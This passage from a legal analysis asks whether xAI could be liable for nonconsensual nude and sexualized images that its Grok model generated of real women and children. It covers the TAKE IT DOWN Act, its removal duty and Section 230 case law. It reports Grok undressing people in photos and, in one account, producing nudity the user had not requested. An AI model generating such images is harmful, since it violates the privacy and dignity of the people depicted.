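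An adult in an ordinary bikini, a leotard or most kinds of underwear falls outside the first item, because the clothing covers everything on the list. The first item therefore excludes most of the images the @Grok account seems to have posted in January 2026, however humiliating the women found them.

Transparent clothing is harder to classify under the TAKE IT DOWN Act than under the CSAM statutes, because the Act requires the body part to be "uncovered." Under the CSAM statutes, prosecutors have to show that a picture exhibits the genitals, which it can do through sheer fabric. A court applying the Act might well hold that a body part visible through sheer fabric is uncovered, but the defense could reasonably argue that the fabric covers it.

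A picture of a fully dressed woman can qualify, because the item on sexual fluids does not require nudity. CCDH counted such pictures as sexualized, so its sample may contain some. If it is unclear whether the liquid in a picture is a sexual fluid, a jury would have to decide.

The statute lists the item on sexually explicit conduct as a subdivision of "the display or transfer of bodily sexual fluids," where it makes no grammatical sense. Courts will probably treat it as a separate item, because otherwise the words would have no effect. That could bring in some bikini pictures, because the U.S. Code definition of sexually explicit conduct includes the lascivious exhibition of the genitals or pubic area "of any person," including adults. Congress declared in 1994 that such an exhibition does not require nudity. A prosecutor could argue that a picture of a woman in a bikini is an intimate visual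 depiction if the pose and framing center on her covered genitals. This is the best textual support for Riana Pfefferkorn's view that many of the skimpiest bikini pictures could be illegal.

The argument has serious weaknesses. If covered body parts could qualify in this way, the word "uncovered" in the first item would lose much of its purpose. The 1994 declaration was about child pornography statutes, which courts have read broadly to protect children. *House Report 119-82* describes the fakes in the bill as "realistic, computer-generated pornographic images and videos," a description few people would apply to a swimsuit picture. A conviction on this theory would be vulnerable on appeal. The appeals court could settle the question, but Congress could do so sooner by moving one clause.

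### Whether xAI publishes what Grok posts

The offense applies to "any person" who uses an online service to "knowingly publish" a forgery. Congress defined neither "knowingly" nor "publish." In ordinary English, to publish a picture is to make it public. When @Grok replied under a woman's photo, xAI's software made a picture public from xAI's own account. It is hard to define "publish" in a way that covers a user who posts a picture but not a company whose account posts one.

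In the private app, only the user who requested the picture receives it, so it is less clear that the picture has been published. Congress could have written a rule that clearly covered this. The 2022 law from which it took the definition applies to anyone who "discloses" an image, which means to "transfer, publish, distribute, or make accessible." For the crime, Congress used only "publish." The more natural meaning of that word is posting in public, but the exceptions suggest a broader one. They allow good-faith disclosures to a police officer, and nobody would need that exception if publishing always meant posting in public. If a court accepted that argument, delivering a fake nude of a woman to the stranger who requested it could count as publishing.

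On the narrower meaning, the Act fits the Grok episode poorly, because the pictures that Grok's account published were mostly not nude and the nude pictures seem to have come mostly from an app that published nothing. The Act does not make it an offense to create or keep a fake nude of an adult. The Act becomes relevant when the user posts the picture somewhere, and the user is then the publisher.

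xAI's best defense for the nude pictures that @Grok did post is that the Act requires the publisher to act "knowingly." As with CSAM, the software probably posted them before any employee saw them. It is also unclear how much an employee would have to know. The Act applies "knowingly" to publishing a digital forgery but lists the lack of consent separately, with no stated knowledge requirement. For authentic images, by contrast, the publisher must have known, or reasonably should have known, that the person expected privacy. This difference suggests that someone who knowingly publishes a forgery can violate the Act even without knowing that the person depicted did not consent.

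A court might not accept that. In *X-Citement Video*, the Supreme Court applied "knowingly" to the performer's age, although the grammar suggested otherwise, because age separated criminal from lawful conduct. Consent plays the same role here. Applying "knowingly" to the lack of consent would hardly affect users who request nudes of strangers, but xAI could point to one more fact that its staff did not know.

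A later complaint can't make the original posting a knowing act, so prosecutors would have to argue that leaving a picture online is a form of publishing it. The separate civil duty, which gives platforms 48 hours to remove a picture, suggests that Congress did not regard leaving it online as publishing.

### The access-provider defense

Congress put the new crime in section 223 of the Communications Act, an older provision on obscene and harassing communications that has its own defenses. The amendment notes in Counsel Stack's *Obscene or harassing telephone calls in the District of Columbia* show that Congress extended one of them, section 223(e)(1), to the new offense in 2025. That defense, as worded in the U.S. Code (2011), protects a person from liability "solely for providing access or connection" to a network that the person does not control. It includes transmission, intermediate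 storage and "access software," as long as the service does not include creating the content.

A broadband company could rely on this defense, but xAI could not, at least for pictures that Grok made, because xAI created the content. xAI might reply that access software includes tools that "reorganize, or translate content," but the same definition excludes tools that create content, and giving a clothed woman a naked body is more than reorganizing her photograph. The defense does not protect X Corp. either, because it excludes companies that provide access to an offending system they own or control, and X Corp. controls X.

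Paragraph (e)(4) of the same section may be more useful to xAI. Under it, an employer is liable for what an employee or agent does only if the conduct is within the scope of the job and the employer either knew of it and authorized or ratified it, or recklessly disregarded it. This protects employers more than the general rule on corporate crime, which dates from 1909.

Prosecutors could plausibly show recklessness from the first week of January 2026, when newspapers around the world were describing the pictures. They would still need to show that an employee committed the offense. Grok cannot count as that employee, since the law generally treats a computer program as a tool, not an agent.

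### Whether prosecutors can charge only the user

xAI's general position, that the person who prompts Grok is the one responsible, has some support in this statute. The user chooses the victim and usually knows whether she agreed. By tagging @Grok in a public thread, the user also intends the result to appear in public. Prosecutors can charge him even though xAI's account did the posting, because federal law punishes someone who willfully causes a criminal act as if he had performed it himself.

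The rest of section 223 also helps xAI. Other offenses in the section cover people who knowingly let a facility they control be used for a forbidden communication and intend that use. Congress wrote no such offense for digital forgeries. It required platforms to remove them instead, so one could conclude that it wanted to prosecute the people who post these images and only regulate the companies that host them.

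This conclusion treats xAI as a host. X Corp. may be one, but xAI made the pictures and put them online. The offense covers any person, which normally includes companies, as in the CSAM statutes. The text does not limit each picture to one offender. If the victim is an adult, causing harm is enough, so xAI could not defend itself by showing that it bore her no ill will. Congress also extended the access-provider defense to this offense in 2025, which would have been pointless if only individual users could commit it.

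The Act's text does not exempt xAI, but the company is protected by the difficulty of proving that anyone there knew of a particular nude image before Grok posted it. If xAI were prosecuted over such an image, a court could settle what "publish" means early in the case, when ruling on a motion to dismiss. A court might also settle it in a prosecution of a user, if his lawyer argued that Grok had published the image rather than the user. Section 230 would not block either criminal case.

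### The removal duty

Under the second part of the Act, a covered platform must give people a way to report intimate images of themselves that somebody published without their consent. The request must be in writing and must contain:

- a physical or electronic signature;
- enough information for the platform to find the picture;
- a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that the picture is not consensual, with any information that helps the platform judge this;
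- contact details.

An authorized representative can file the request on the person's behalf. Once the platform receives a valid request, it must remove the picture as soon as possible and within 48 hours. By the same deadline, it must make "reasonable efforts" to find and remove any known identical copies. It must also explain the process on the platform in plain language, where people will see it.

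X's duty to remove pictures is broader than the crime of posting them. The person requesting removal does not have to show that the picture harmed her or that it is not a matter of public concern. The duty covers intimate visual depictions generally and does not require a fake to be realistic, so X may have to remove an obvious forgery even if posting it was not a crime. The duty has no exception for CSAM, so a child's parents can use it too. It applies whether a user or Grok's own account posted the picture. The Act does not exclude older pictures, so someone who finds a nude from January 2026 still on X can demand its removal now.

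If a platform removes a picture in good faith because the circumstances make it apparent that the picture was published unlawfully, the platform is not liable for the removal, even if the picture turns out to be lawful. A platform that keeps a picture up has no equivalent protection, although the Act requires only that it "reasonably comply."

The Act requires a platform to delete a picture and its known identical copies only after a victim has found and reported it, which does not stop Grok from generating more. A user can ask for another picture a minute later, and because image models rarely produce exactly the same picture twice, the victim will usually have to find and report the new one too. The Act does not require a company to filter prompts, check outputs or disable the editing of real people's photos. In January 2026, it was restrictions on generation that reduced the number of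 these images.

### X, the Grok app and the definition of a covered platform

A service is a covered platform if it serves the public and "primarily provides a forum for user-generated content." X clearly meets this definition, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the removal duty, treats it as a covered platform. Before the deadline, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson wrote to more than a dozen companies to remind them of their obligations. FOX LA's *FTC chairman urges companies to adhere with Take It Down Act* (2026) lists X among the recipients.

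The standalone Grok app is a harder case because users talk to a model and receive its output in private, which does not sound like a forum. But the Act's alternative definition covers a service that publishes, curates, hosts or makes available nonconsensual intimate images in the regular course of its business. The FTC appears to believe that this can include generators. In May 2026 it sent warning letters to 12 "nudify" sites and told them to "immediately come into compliance," according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026).

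A warning letter lacks the authority of a court ruling, and those sites are easier targets than Grok because their business is undressing people, whereas xAI sells a general chatbot and forbids using it for nudification. The FTC would have to show that Grok supplied such images so routinely that they were part of xAI's ordinary trade. Evidence about the app's output, such as AI Forensics' finding that it would produce full nudity, would help. A court decision against one of the 12 sites would at least establish whether making a picture for a single customer counts as making it available.

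Victims might gain little even if the app were covered. A removal request has to identify a picture published on the platform, and a woman can't report a picture in a stranger's account if she has never seen it. The FTC's general power over unfair and deceptive business practices, which the Act expressly preserves, may be more useful because the FTC could use it to challenge the app's safeguards.

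### Prosecutions and enforcement so far

James Strahler II, of Columbus, Ohio, became the first person convicted under the Act when he pleaded guilty in April 2026. He had harassed women with calls, messages and AI-made sexual pictures of them. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio reports in *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes* that he had more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based AI models on his phone. On September 8, a judge sentenced him to 15 years.

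Strahler's 15-year sentence is a poor guide to what the Act does by itself. *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports that he also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse, and that he had posted hundreds of pictures to a website devoted to such abuse. Publishing a digital forgery carries at most two or three years in prison, so most of the 15 years must come from the other crimes.

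Court Watch's *The Rabbit Hole*, a review of federal court files from July 2026, found three successful prosecutions that used the Act. Each defendant had targeted several women, according to the summary in Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026). Court Watch doubted that the Act would be as effective against "more isolated and targeted" abuse, citing people on X who alter women's photos with Grok as an example. That doubt seems reasonable, because a federal prosecutor with limited time will prefer to charge a stalker with many victims over a stranger who posted one picture, even though both may have committed the offense.

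TRAC, which compiles federal enforcement data, reports only two prosecutions and two convictions in fiscal year 2026 under all of section 223, including its older offenses. Its figure may differ from Court Watch's three because of the period covered or how TRAC classifies cases with several charges.

In June 2026 the Justice Department also seized website domains that had carried forged nude and sexual images of famous women (TechSpot, *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*, 2026). The Act's forfeiture provision would fit such a seizure, though the department can also use other laws.

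The removal duty has a shorter enforcement record. The FTC (2026) announced that it had begun enforcement in May and published guidance for victims and businesses. Smalley, a reporter for The Record, writes that companies face fines of up to $53,088 per violation, and that the FTC sent platforms letters telling them to give each removal request an identifying number so that victims can track it. The Act does not require this. The law firm Wiley, in *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance*, more cautiously describes the letters as combining legal responsibilities with "additional suggestions." A platform that ignored only the suggestions would probably not be breaking the law.

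It is hard for outsiders to judge X's compliance, because the Act does not require platforms to disclose how many requests they receive or how quickly they respond. Over a quarter of the images of children in CCDH's sample were still online in mid-January, which is not encouraging, but the 48-hour rule did not yet apply to X, and the sample was not drawn from images that victims had reported.

The FTC depends heavily on complaints to learn about violations. *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (FTC, 2026), issued in September, directs people to a special website if a platform has not removed a picture or answered within 48 hours. The Act gives victims no right to sue over a missed deadline, so they depend on the FTC to act. The FTC could determine whether X complies by demanding the company's log of requests and comparing the time of each request with the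 time of removal.

### The censorship objection

The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two civil liberties groups, objected to the removal duty before Congress passed it. They accept that nonconsensual intimate images do great harm, but they worry that a platform that has two days to decide and faces a fine for keeping the wrong picture will delete almost anything reported, including lawful pornography and journalism. The law professor Jess Miers makes the same criticism in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), calling the law "a weapon of mass censorship."

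The Act's text supports much of these critics' case. Unlike copyright law's similar notice-and-removal system, the TAKE IT DOWN Act does not let the person who posted the material contest its removal, and it does not make people who knowingly file false notices liable for damages. It shields platforms from liability only for removing material, so deleting is always the cautious choice. The Electronic Frontier Foundation has also warned about encrypted private messages, which a service cannot inspect. Congress excluded email from the removal duty but did not expressly exclude other private messaging.

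Supporters answer that platforms were too slow when removal was voluntary. Their best-known example is Elliston Berry, who was 14 when a classmate used an AI app to turn one of her photos into a fake nude and circulated it on Snapchat. Her mother spent more than eight months asking the company to remove the pictures. It did so only after Senator Ted Cruz, who introduced the Act, contacted it personally, according to TheBlaze's *Take It Down Act targets deepfake perverts exploiting teens online*, an opinion column supporting the bill. NCMEC and survivors also support the Act, according to NCMEC's *U.S. TAKE IT DOWN Act to have global impact*.

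Berry's case is a strong argument for a deadline, since very few victims can get a senator to call a company. It is a weaker argument against the critics' proposed safeguards, because a rule against false requests or a right to contest a removal would not have kept her pictures online. Supporters can fairly reply that the duty covers only intimate images, and that a request must be signed by the person shown or someone she has authorized. These limits make abuse harder, but they depend on the platform to check each request, and it runs no legal risk if it skips the check and deletes the picture in good faith.

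For Grok's images, the disagreement is mostly about swimwear. If a woman reports a Grok picture of herself in an ordinary bikini, the Act probably doesn't require X to remove it, but X can do so to be safe. The critics would call that overremoval, while Pfefferkorn saw it as a practical benefit. Deleting that picture suppresses hardly any valuable speech. A platform does more harm if the same caution leads it to delete a newsworthy photograph because a politician has reported it as intimate.

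The Act does not require platforms to record or publish how many of the pictures they remove were lawful, and nobody can measure the balance without that number. A platform that refused a removal request and then fought an FTC penalty could ask a court to decide whether the removal duty violates the First Amendment. If the court struck down the duty, publishing a digital forgery would still be a crime, because Congress provided that the rest of the Act stands when a court invalidates one part.

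## Whether Section 230 protects a company from its own model's images

Most of the people and public bodies trying to hold xAI responsible for Grok's images have brought civil claims, and Section 230 can defeat many civil claims before trial. Whether it protects xAI depends mostly on whether someone other than xAI "provided" the image that Grok generates when it undresses a person in a photograph.

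### The text and its exceptions

Under Section 230's main provision, subsection (c)(1), no provider or user of an "interactive computer service" may be treated as the "publisher or speaker" of information "provided by another information content provider." The term "interactive computer service" is broad enough to include websites, apps and social networks. Subsection (f)(3) defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" online. Because of the words "in part," a picture can have several providers, and a company that is one of them gets no protection for that picture.

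Courts usually apply a three-part test, described in the law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta*. The defendant must show that it provides or uses an interactive computer service, that the claim would treat it as the publisher or speaker of the disputed information, and that the information came from another information content provider. Grok probably counts as an interactive computer service, since its users connect to xAI's servers, and a claim that xAI published a fake nude plainly treats xAI as a publisher. The main dispute is therefore whether the image came from someone other than xAI.

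Subsection (c)(2) separately protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. It would not help a company that made the material, because it assumes the platform is moderating someone else's content, as Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* points out.

Subsection (e) contains Section 230's exceptions, including one for the enforcement of federal criminal law. Congress expressly named some of the statutes this exception covers, including section 223 of the Communications Act, where it later put the TAKE IT DOWN Act's crime; chapter 110 of Title 18, which contains the CSAM statutes; and the obscenity chapter, which contains section 1466A.

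State criminal law has no such exemption. States may enforce laws consistent with Section 230, but "no liability may be imposed" under inconsistent ones. In *Backpage.com v. McKenna* (2012), a federal court blocked a Washington statute that made it a crime to publish certain sex advertisements depicting minors, partly because Section 230 probably overrode it. A state prosecutor who charged xAI under a deepfake law would therefore face the same argument over who provided the picture that a woman would face if she sued for damages.

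Section 230 also has no exemption for most civil suits. Congress added one in 2018 for some sex trafficking claims, but these will rarely fit an altered photograph. Intellectual property claims are also exempt, but the appeals courts disagree about which claims qualify. The Third Circuit held in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021) that the exemption covers a state-law claim over the commercial use of a person's likeness, while the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, limits it to federal intellectual property law.

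Section 230's criminal-law exception does not clearly cover the TAKE IT DOWN Act's 48-hour removal duty, which is a civil rule in a new section, 223a, so a platform could argue that Section 230 blocks a penalty for leaving up a user's post. That argument would probably fail because a later, more specific statute normally prevails over an earlier, general one, and because the duty would otherwise have almost no effect.

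### Whether Masha's Law enforces criminal law

Masha's Law is harder to classify because it creates a civil claim inside chapter 110. Subsection (e)(1) lists that chapter and does not expressly limit its enforcement to prosecutors, so a victim could argue that a suit under Masha's Law enforces it.

But the wording around that reference suggests that Congress thought of the listed chapters as criminal statutes, since the heading is "No effect on criminal law" and the list ends with "any other Federal criminal statute." In *Doe v. Bates* (2006), a federal court in Texas rejected a similar argument in a civil suit against Yahoo over CSAM in an online group. The First Circuit held in *Jane Doe No. 1 v. Backpage.com* (2016) that a trafficking victim's civil suit does not count as enforcement of criminal law.

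A Grok plaintiff could distinguish the First Circuit's case because the trafficking law is not in one of the chapters that Congress named. But when Congress responded in 2018 to rulings like that one, it wrote an express exception for civil trafficking claims and none for Masha's Law, so Section 230 probably does apply to a Masha's Law claim. That would matter a great deal to a victim suing a company that merely hosted an image. But if a court held that xAI had helped to create the image, Section 230 would give xAI no defense to any claim.

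### How courts decide who developed the content

Congress did not say how much a company has to contribute before it is responsible for content "in part." The leading case is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a full Ninth Circuit decision about a website that matched people looking for housing. The site required users to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they would bring children, then used the answers to filter listings. The court held that the site had helped develop the allegedly discriminatory content. Section 230 still protected the site from claims over its open comments box, where users wrote whatever they liked.

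The court's test was whether a website "contributes materially to the alleged illegality" of the content. Its example bears closely on nudification. A site can correct the spelling in a user's message and keep its protection, but it loses that protection if it deletes the word "not" from a message saying that somebody did not steal a work of art, because the edit turns an innocent statement into a libel.

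In *FTC v. Accusearch* (2009), the Tenth Circuit applied similar reasoning to a company that sold confidential telephone records. Customers asked for the records, outside researchers obtained them, and Accusearch passed them on. The court held that a service is responsible for developing content if it "specifically encourages development of what is offensive" about it. Accusearch had done so by soliciting requests for protected records and paying researchers to find them, and it could not shift responsibility to its customers.

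In *Jones v. Dirty World* (2014), the Sixth Circuit held that a site operator does not materially contribute to someone else's libel by selecting or endorsing it. Users of a gossip site had posted false claims about a schoolteacher, and the site's operator had selected their posts and added mocking comments. A jury awarded her $338,000, but the appeals court reversed the judgment, defining a material contribution as "being responsible for what makes the displayed content allegedly unlawful."

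Courts often say that providing "neutral tools" is not a material contribution. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), a man used a social network to find a heroin dealer and died from the drugs he bought. The network had recommended groups to him and sent him notifications, but the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 protected it because those features worked the same way whatever users were discussing. Neutrality therefore depends on whether a feature treats lawful and unlawful content alike, and a company doesn't meet that standard just by having no particular victim in mind.

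### One edit under these tests

Suppose a user uploads a lawful photo of a clothed woman with a short written request, and Grok returns a realistic nude. The model drew the naked body, which is what makes the image unlawful to publish. As with the deleted "not" in *Roommates.com*, the edit itself makes harmless material harmful. Under *Dirty World*, xAI would be responsible for what makes the image unlawful.

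Section 230(f)(3) requires only that xAI had a part in creating the picture, and it is hard to say that it had none when its model produced almost everything new in it. One could object that the user supplied the illegal element by asking for nudity, since the law forbids publishing a fake nude of this woman whatever the details of the invented body. On this view the model only carried out the request, much as an ordinary image editor makes illegal pictures when its user wants them. But the user of an ordinary editor decides what to paint, while Grok's user leaves the body, skin, lighting and pose almost entirely to the model.

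Whether Section 230 protects xAI could depend on the user's request. If a user uploads an image that is already explicit and asks Grok to brighten it, the edit does not contribute to the illegality, and Section 230 might well protect xAI. If he uploads a face and a nude photograph and asks Grok to combine them, he supplies both parts, but Grok creates the forgery by joining them. xAI's position is weakest when Grok goes further than the user asked. The journalist Jess Weatherbed reported in August 2025 that "Spicy" mode had given her partly nude video of a famous singer when she had not specifically requested nudity.

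*Accusearch* also makes encouragement relevant, which helps a plaintiff who can show that xAI promoted Grok for altering photographs of real people without their consent. Evidence that xAI promoted "Spicy" mode would probably not be enough on its own to show that.

### The case for immunity

Jess Miers, the law professor who criticized the TAKE IT DOWN Act, argued in 2023 that Section 230 should protect generative AI. In her view, a chatbot produces nothing until a user prompts it, and builds its answers from patterns in material that other people wrote. She compared that output to the predictive text and search excerpts that courts had treated as third-party information. She also feared that, without this protection, developers would severely restrict their models and only the largest companies could afford the lawsuits.

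Earlier cases partly support this view, because courts have protected companies whose automated systems changed how other people's information appeared. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), the Sixth Circuit held that Section 230 protected Google after its search excerpt placed words about a child indecency case next to the name of a man unconnected to it. In *Marshall's Locksmith v. Google* (2019), the D.C. Circuit protected search companies that had turned fraudulent locksmiths' false addresses into pins on a map. The pins were new images, but the locksmiths had supplied the false information they showed.

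Section 230's definitions also help the company. They include providers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content" among interactive computer services, so Congress expected protected services to do more than display files unchanged.

These precedents fit a chatbot that summarizes a web page much better than they fit Grok's edits. Google's map pin showed a location that a locksmith had supplied. When Grok edits a photograph of a woman, it generates a body that didn't come from any third party, and the claim against xAI arises because that body is not hers.

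### The case against immunity

Section 230's two main authors both say it does not protect generated content. Senator Ron Wyden said so when commenting on Grok, and former Republican congressman Chris Cox takes the same view, according to Brown in *Does Section 230 Protect AI*. Courts are not bound by their view.

Justice Neil Gorsuch raised the question during the Supreme Court's hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google* in February 2023. He said that AI can generate poetry and polemics, that such content "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content," and that it "is not protected." He took those verbs from Section 230's list of what software may do. He made the remark while asking a question and told the lawyers to assume he was right, so it is not a holding, though people often quote it as one. The Court decided the case that May without interpreting Section 230.

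Most scholars who have written on the subject expect the defense to fail for newly generated content. Ari Waldman, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, told Axios that X would have immunity if a third party had created the images, but that immunity "does not automatically apply" when people create them with the company's own AI tools. The law professor Eugene Volokh responds to the argument that a model only rearranges its training data. According to the Daily Journal article, he notes that people also speak by rearranging words and patterns they have met before, and they remain liable for libels they compose that way.

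It is hard to identify a traditional author of a model's output. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* observes that the user does not write the output, the developer does not choose the specific response, and the model is not a legal person. But (f)(3) covers anyone responsible, even partly, for creating or developing the information, whether or not they count as its author. A company that trains and runs a model can therefore be responsible for its output without having planned a particular picture.

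### Rulings since 2025

As of early January 2026, US courts had not decided whether a generative model creates its output or merely hosts it, according to *Outcry over Grok images highlights key US legal question about AI* (Swift, 2026). The most relevant ruling came two months later, in a dispute over ads for Chinese penny stocks.

The plaintiffs in *Bouck v. Meta* alleged that scammers had used Facebook and Instagram ads to draw them into an investment fraud, and that Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool had used generative AI to write some of the ads' text and make some of their images. On March 24, 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg, of the federal court for Northern California, refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He accepted that the tool would not have produced the wording without "inspiration from the scammers," but held that the wording "is still the creation of Meta."

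That reasoning applies quite directly to Grok. When an advertiser asks for an ad promising enormous returns, Meta's model supplies new words and pictures that serve that purpose, just as xAI's model supplies the body shown in a sexual picture that a Grok user requests. The customer chooses the illegal aim in both cases. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman 2026) suggests that *Bouck* could be read to deny protection whenever a model produces something new instead of just repeating material from its index or its user.

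On the same day, Judge Seeborg dismissed a companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta*. The plaintiffs alleged that Meta's algorithms spread the fraudulent ads, but he held that Section 230 barred the claim because the scammers alone had created them. For Section 230 purposes, the two decisions distinguish generating content from distributing it.

*Bouck* is a limited precedent because a trial judge's decision binds no other judge, and at that stage the judge had to assume that the plaintiffs' account of the tool was true. He then dismissed the suit in June because a federal securities law barred it. The plaintiffs had overcome Meta's Section 230 defense by arguing that Meta helped make the false statements, but that argument also turned the case into a securities claim that they could not bring under state law. A different judge in the same court dismissed two similar suits on that ground in July.

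Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, calls this pattern a "switcheroo." It also happened in *Roommates.com*, where the Ninth Circuit ruled in 2012 that the housing laws did not cover the choice of a roommate. No securities law blocks claims by the people in Grok's pictures, but they still have to prove every element of those claims after they defeat Section 230.

In *Bouck*, Meta also said that no person had seen the warning signs because an automated system had reviewed the ads. The judge replied that Meta had chosen to use such a system and could not plead ignorance because "it tasked some software program with doing the first pass." Goldman thinks this is too superficial an answer to the hard question of what a company knows when software does its checking. If other civil judges followed the judge's reasoning, xAI could not defend itself by saying that no employee had seen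 a picture, although a criminal conviction would still require proof of what its people knew.

Other rulings provide less direct evidence:

- In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court rejected a radio host's claim that ChatGPT had defamed him. It used ordinary defamation law and did not rely on Section 230.
- In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue over a chatbot that she blamed for her son's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product. The developer had argued free speech, not Section 230, in asking for dismissal.
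- A court held in 2025 that the data company LiveRamp was the information content provider of dossiers it had compiled about people, according to Goldman (2026), in *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*. The case concerned compiled data, but it shows a court applying (f)(3) to a company that turned other people's information into something new.
- Google failed in July 2026 to get the activist Robby Starbuck's suit over false AI statements dismissed, as reported in Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

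Using AI does not by itself remove Section 230 protection. In *Ryan v. X Corp.*, a federal court in California applied Section 230 to X's suspension of a user's account, even though X had allegedly used AI to select the account, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The AI in that case made a decision about a user's own posts and generated no content. Two lawyers at Munger, Tolles & Olson concluded in July 2026 that courts were becoming more reluctant to apply Section 230 to AI-generated content, at least when deciding whether to dismiss a suit early, according to the firm's summary, *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026).

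### What xAI and X have argued

As of December 6, 2026, the press does not seem to have reported xAI invoking Section 230 in any suit over Grok's images. In the San José class action, KQED reports that xAI has argued about where the case should be heard, whether to pause it and whether the plaintiffs may use pseudonyms. xAI can probably still raise a Section 230 defense, because a defendant in federal court can normally do so in its formal answer to the complaint.

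The plaintiffs expect xAI to invoke Section 230. Ashley St. Clair argues in her complaint that the law should not protect the company because material generated and published by Grok is "xAI's own creation" (The Verge, 2026). By July her case was being transferred to a federal court in Texas (Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026)), so judges in two parts of the country may have to consider the question. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, identified the Tennessee teenagers' suit as another possible test.

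xAI has already used language that would suit the defense. It called Grok a "neutral tool" in its case against Terry Wayne Harwood, and in its challenge to Minnesota's nudification law it described Grok's output as "images and videos that users create." Minnesota's lawyers quoted that phrase approvingly in the Minnesota Attorney General's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). They wanted to show that xAI was not itself speaking and so had no free-speech claim of its own. They even cited *Dyroff* and wrote that helping users generate content "is all that Grok Imagine does."

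The state's position is awkward because xAI has a better Section 230 defense against the people depicted in the images if users alone create them. xAI would weaken that defense if it claimed the images as its own speech, since a company's own speech does not come from "another" provider. Neither side's description of Grok in that brief decides who provided an image under (f)(3), but lawyers in the damages suits could quote it.

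In April 2025, X Corp. sued to block a Minnesota law that makes it a crime to share certain deepfakes shortly before an election. X argued that the law violated the First Amendment and that Section 230 overrode it, according to The Star's *Musk's X sues to block Minnesota 'deepfake' law over free speech concerns* (2025).

Judge Laura Provinzino dismissed the Section 230 claim later that year without ruling on its merits. The Minnesota law applies only to someone who knows that the material is a deepfake and intends to hurt a candidate or influence an election's result. X had not shown that it ever shared deepfakes with such an intent, and its lawyer admitted as much at the hearing, so it lacked standing to bring the claim. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* adds that the First Amendment claim survived. The decision therefore does not address images that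 Grok makes. X had described its role in handling users' deepfakes as an "uninvolved, backseat role," a description that would be hard to apply to the @Grok account's public replies.

### X as the host of finished images

When a user downloads a picture from the Grok app and posts it on X, X Corp. has a good Section 230 defense to a claim that it should not have displayed the picture, because somebody else provided it. X Corp. probably keeps that defense after a complaint, because courts have followed *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), which held that a service does not lose its protection when someone notifies it of a libel. The people in the pictures have to use the TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal process instead.

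xAI and X Corp. are separate companies, so even if xAI provided the picture in a reply from the @Grok account, X Corp. could say that xAI is "another information content provider" and that X Corp. only hosted xAI's post. Plaintiffs would answer that X Corp. was partly responsible for developing the picture because it built Grok into its network and added a button for editing other people's photos. The strength of that answer depends on which company designed and controlled those features, which the plaintiffs can establish only through the companies' records.

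The leading case on what a host can still be liable for also involves X. In *Doe v. Twitter*, two young men sued because videos showing them in sexual acts as minors stayed online after they reported the videos. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred their trafficking claims and their claim that Twitter's features had amplified such material. It allowed them to pursue claims that the company had delayed reporting the videos to NCMEC once it knew about them, and that its CSAM reporting tools were defective. The duties behind those claims do not require a platform to decide what to publish. The ruling could help a child whose parents reported a Grok picture to X, if the picture was CSAM and X failed to report it promptly to NCMEC.

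Section 230 also protects users. Someone who reposts a Grok picture that another person requested can invoke it against a civil claim. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), the California Supreme Court held the same for people who share others' statements. The person who wrote the request should not be able to invoke it by calling Grok the provider, because that person is also responsible "in part" for the picture.

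### Claims about how Grok is designed

Plaintiffs can try to avoid the argument over who provided the picture by suing over the product's design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), two teenagers and a 20-year-old died in a high-speed car crash, and one of them had used a Snapchat filter that displayed their speed. The parents alleged that the filter encouraged dangerous driving. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not apply, because the duty to design a reasonably safe product is separate from publishing a user's messages.

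St. Clair similarly alleges that Grok is unreasonably dangerous as designed. Baldocchi, in *Defective by Design*, sees this kind of claim as a possible new route to liability for companies that offer generative AI. The theory fits Grok better than most social networks, since a safer design could refuse to undress people without requiring X to inspect users' posts. But if the only way to fix an alleged defect is to monitor or delete other people's content, courts tend to treat the claim as one about publishing, whatever its label. Here the content would be Grok's own output, so whether this objection applies depends on who provided that output.

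In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit went further and denied protection for recommendations. TikTok's algorithm had shown a ten-year-old girl a video of a dangerous challenge, and she died copying it. The court held that TikTok's selection of videos was its own expression, and that Section 230 protects a company only from claims over other people's expression. Under that reasoning, a new picture that a company's model generates is surely the company's own expression too.

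Other courts have not accepted that view of recommendations. A New York appeals court sided with the platforms in a 2025 case about a racist mass shooting in Buffalo. Hogan Lovells' *A win for online speech in Patterson v. Meta* quotes the court's warning that ruling the other way could "result in the end of the Internet as we know it." But xAI's opponents do not need to rely on *Anderson*. A court can think that Section 230 protects recommendation algorithms and still hold that it does not cover images a company's model creates, as Judge Seeborg did with Meta's ads.

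### Bills to remove the protection

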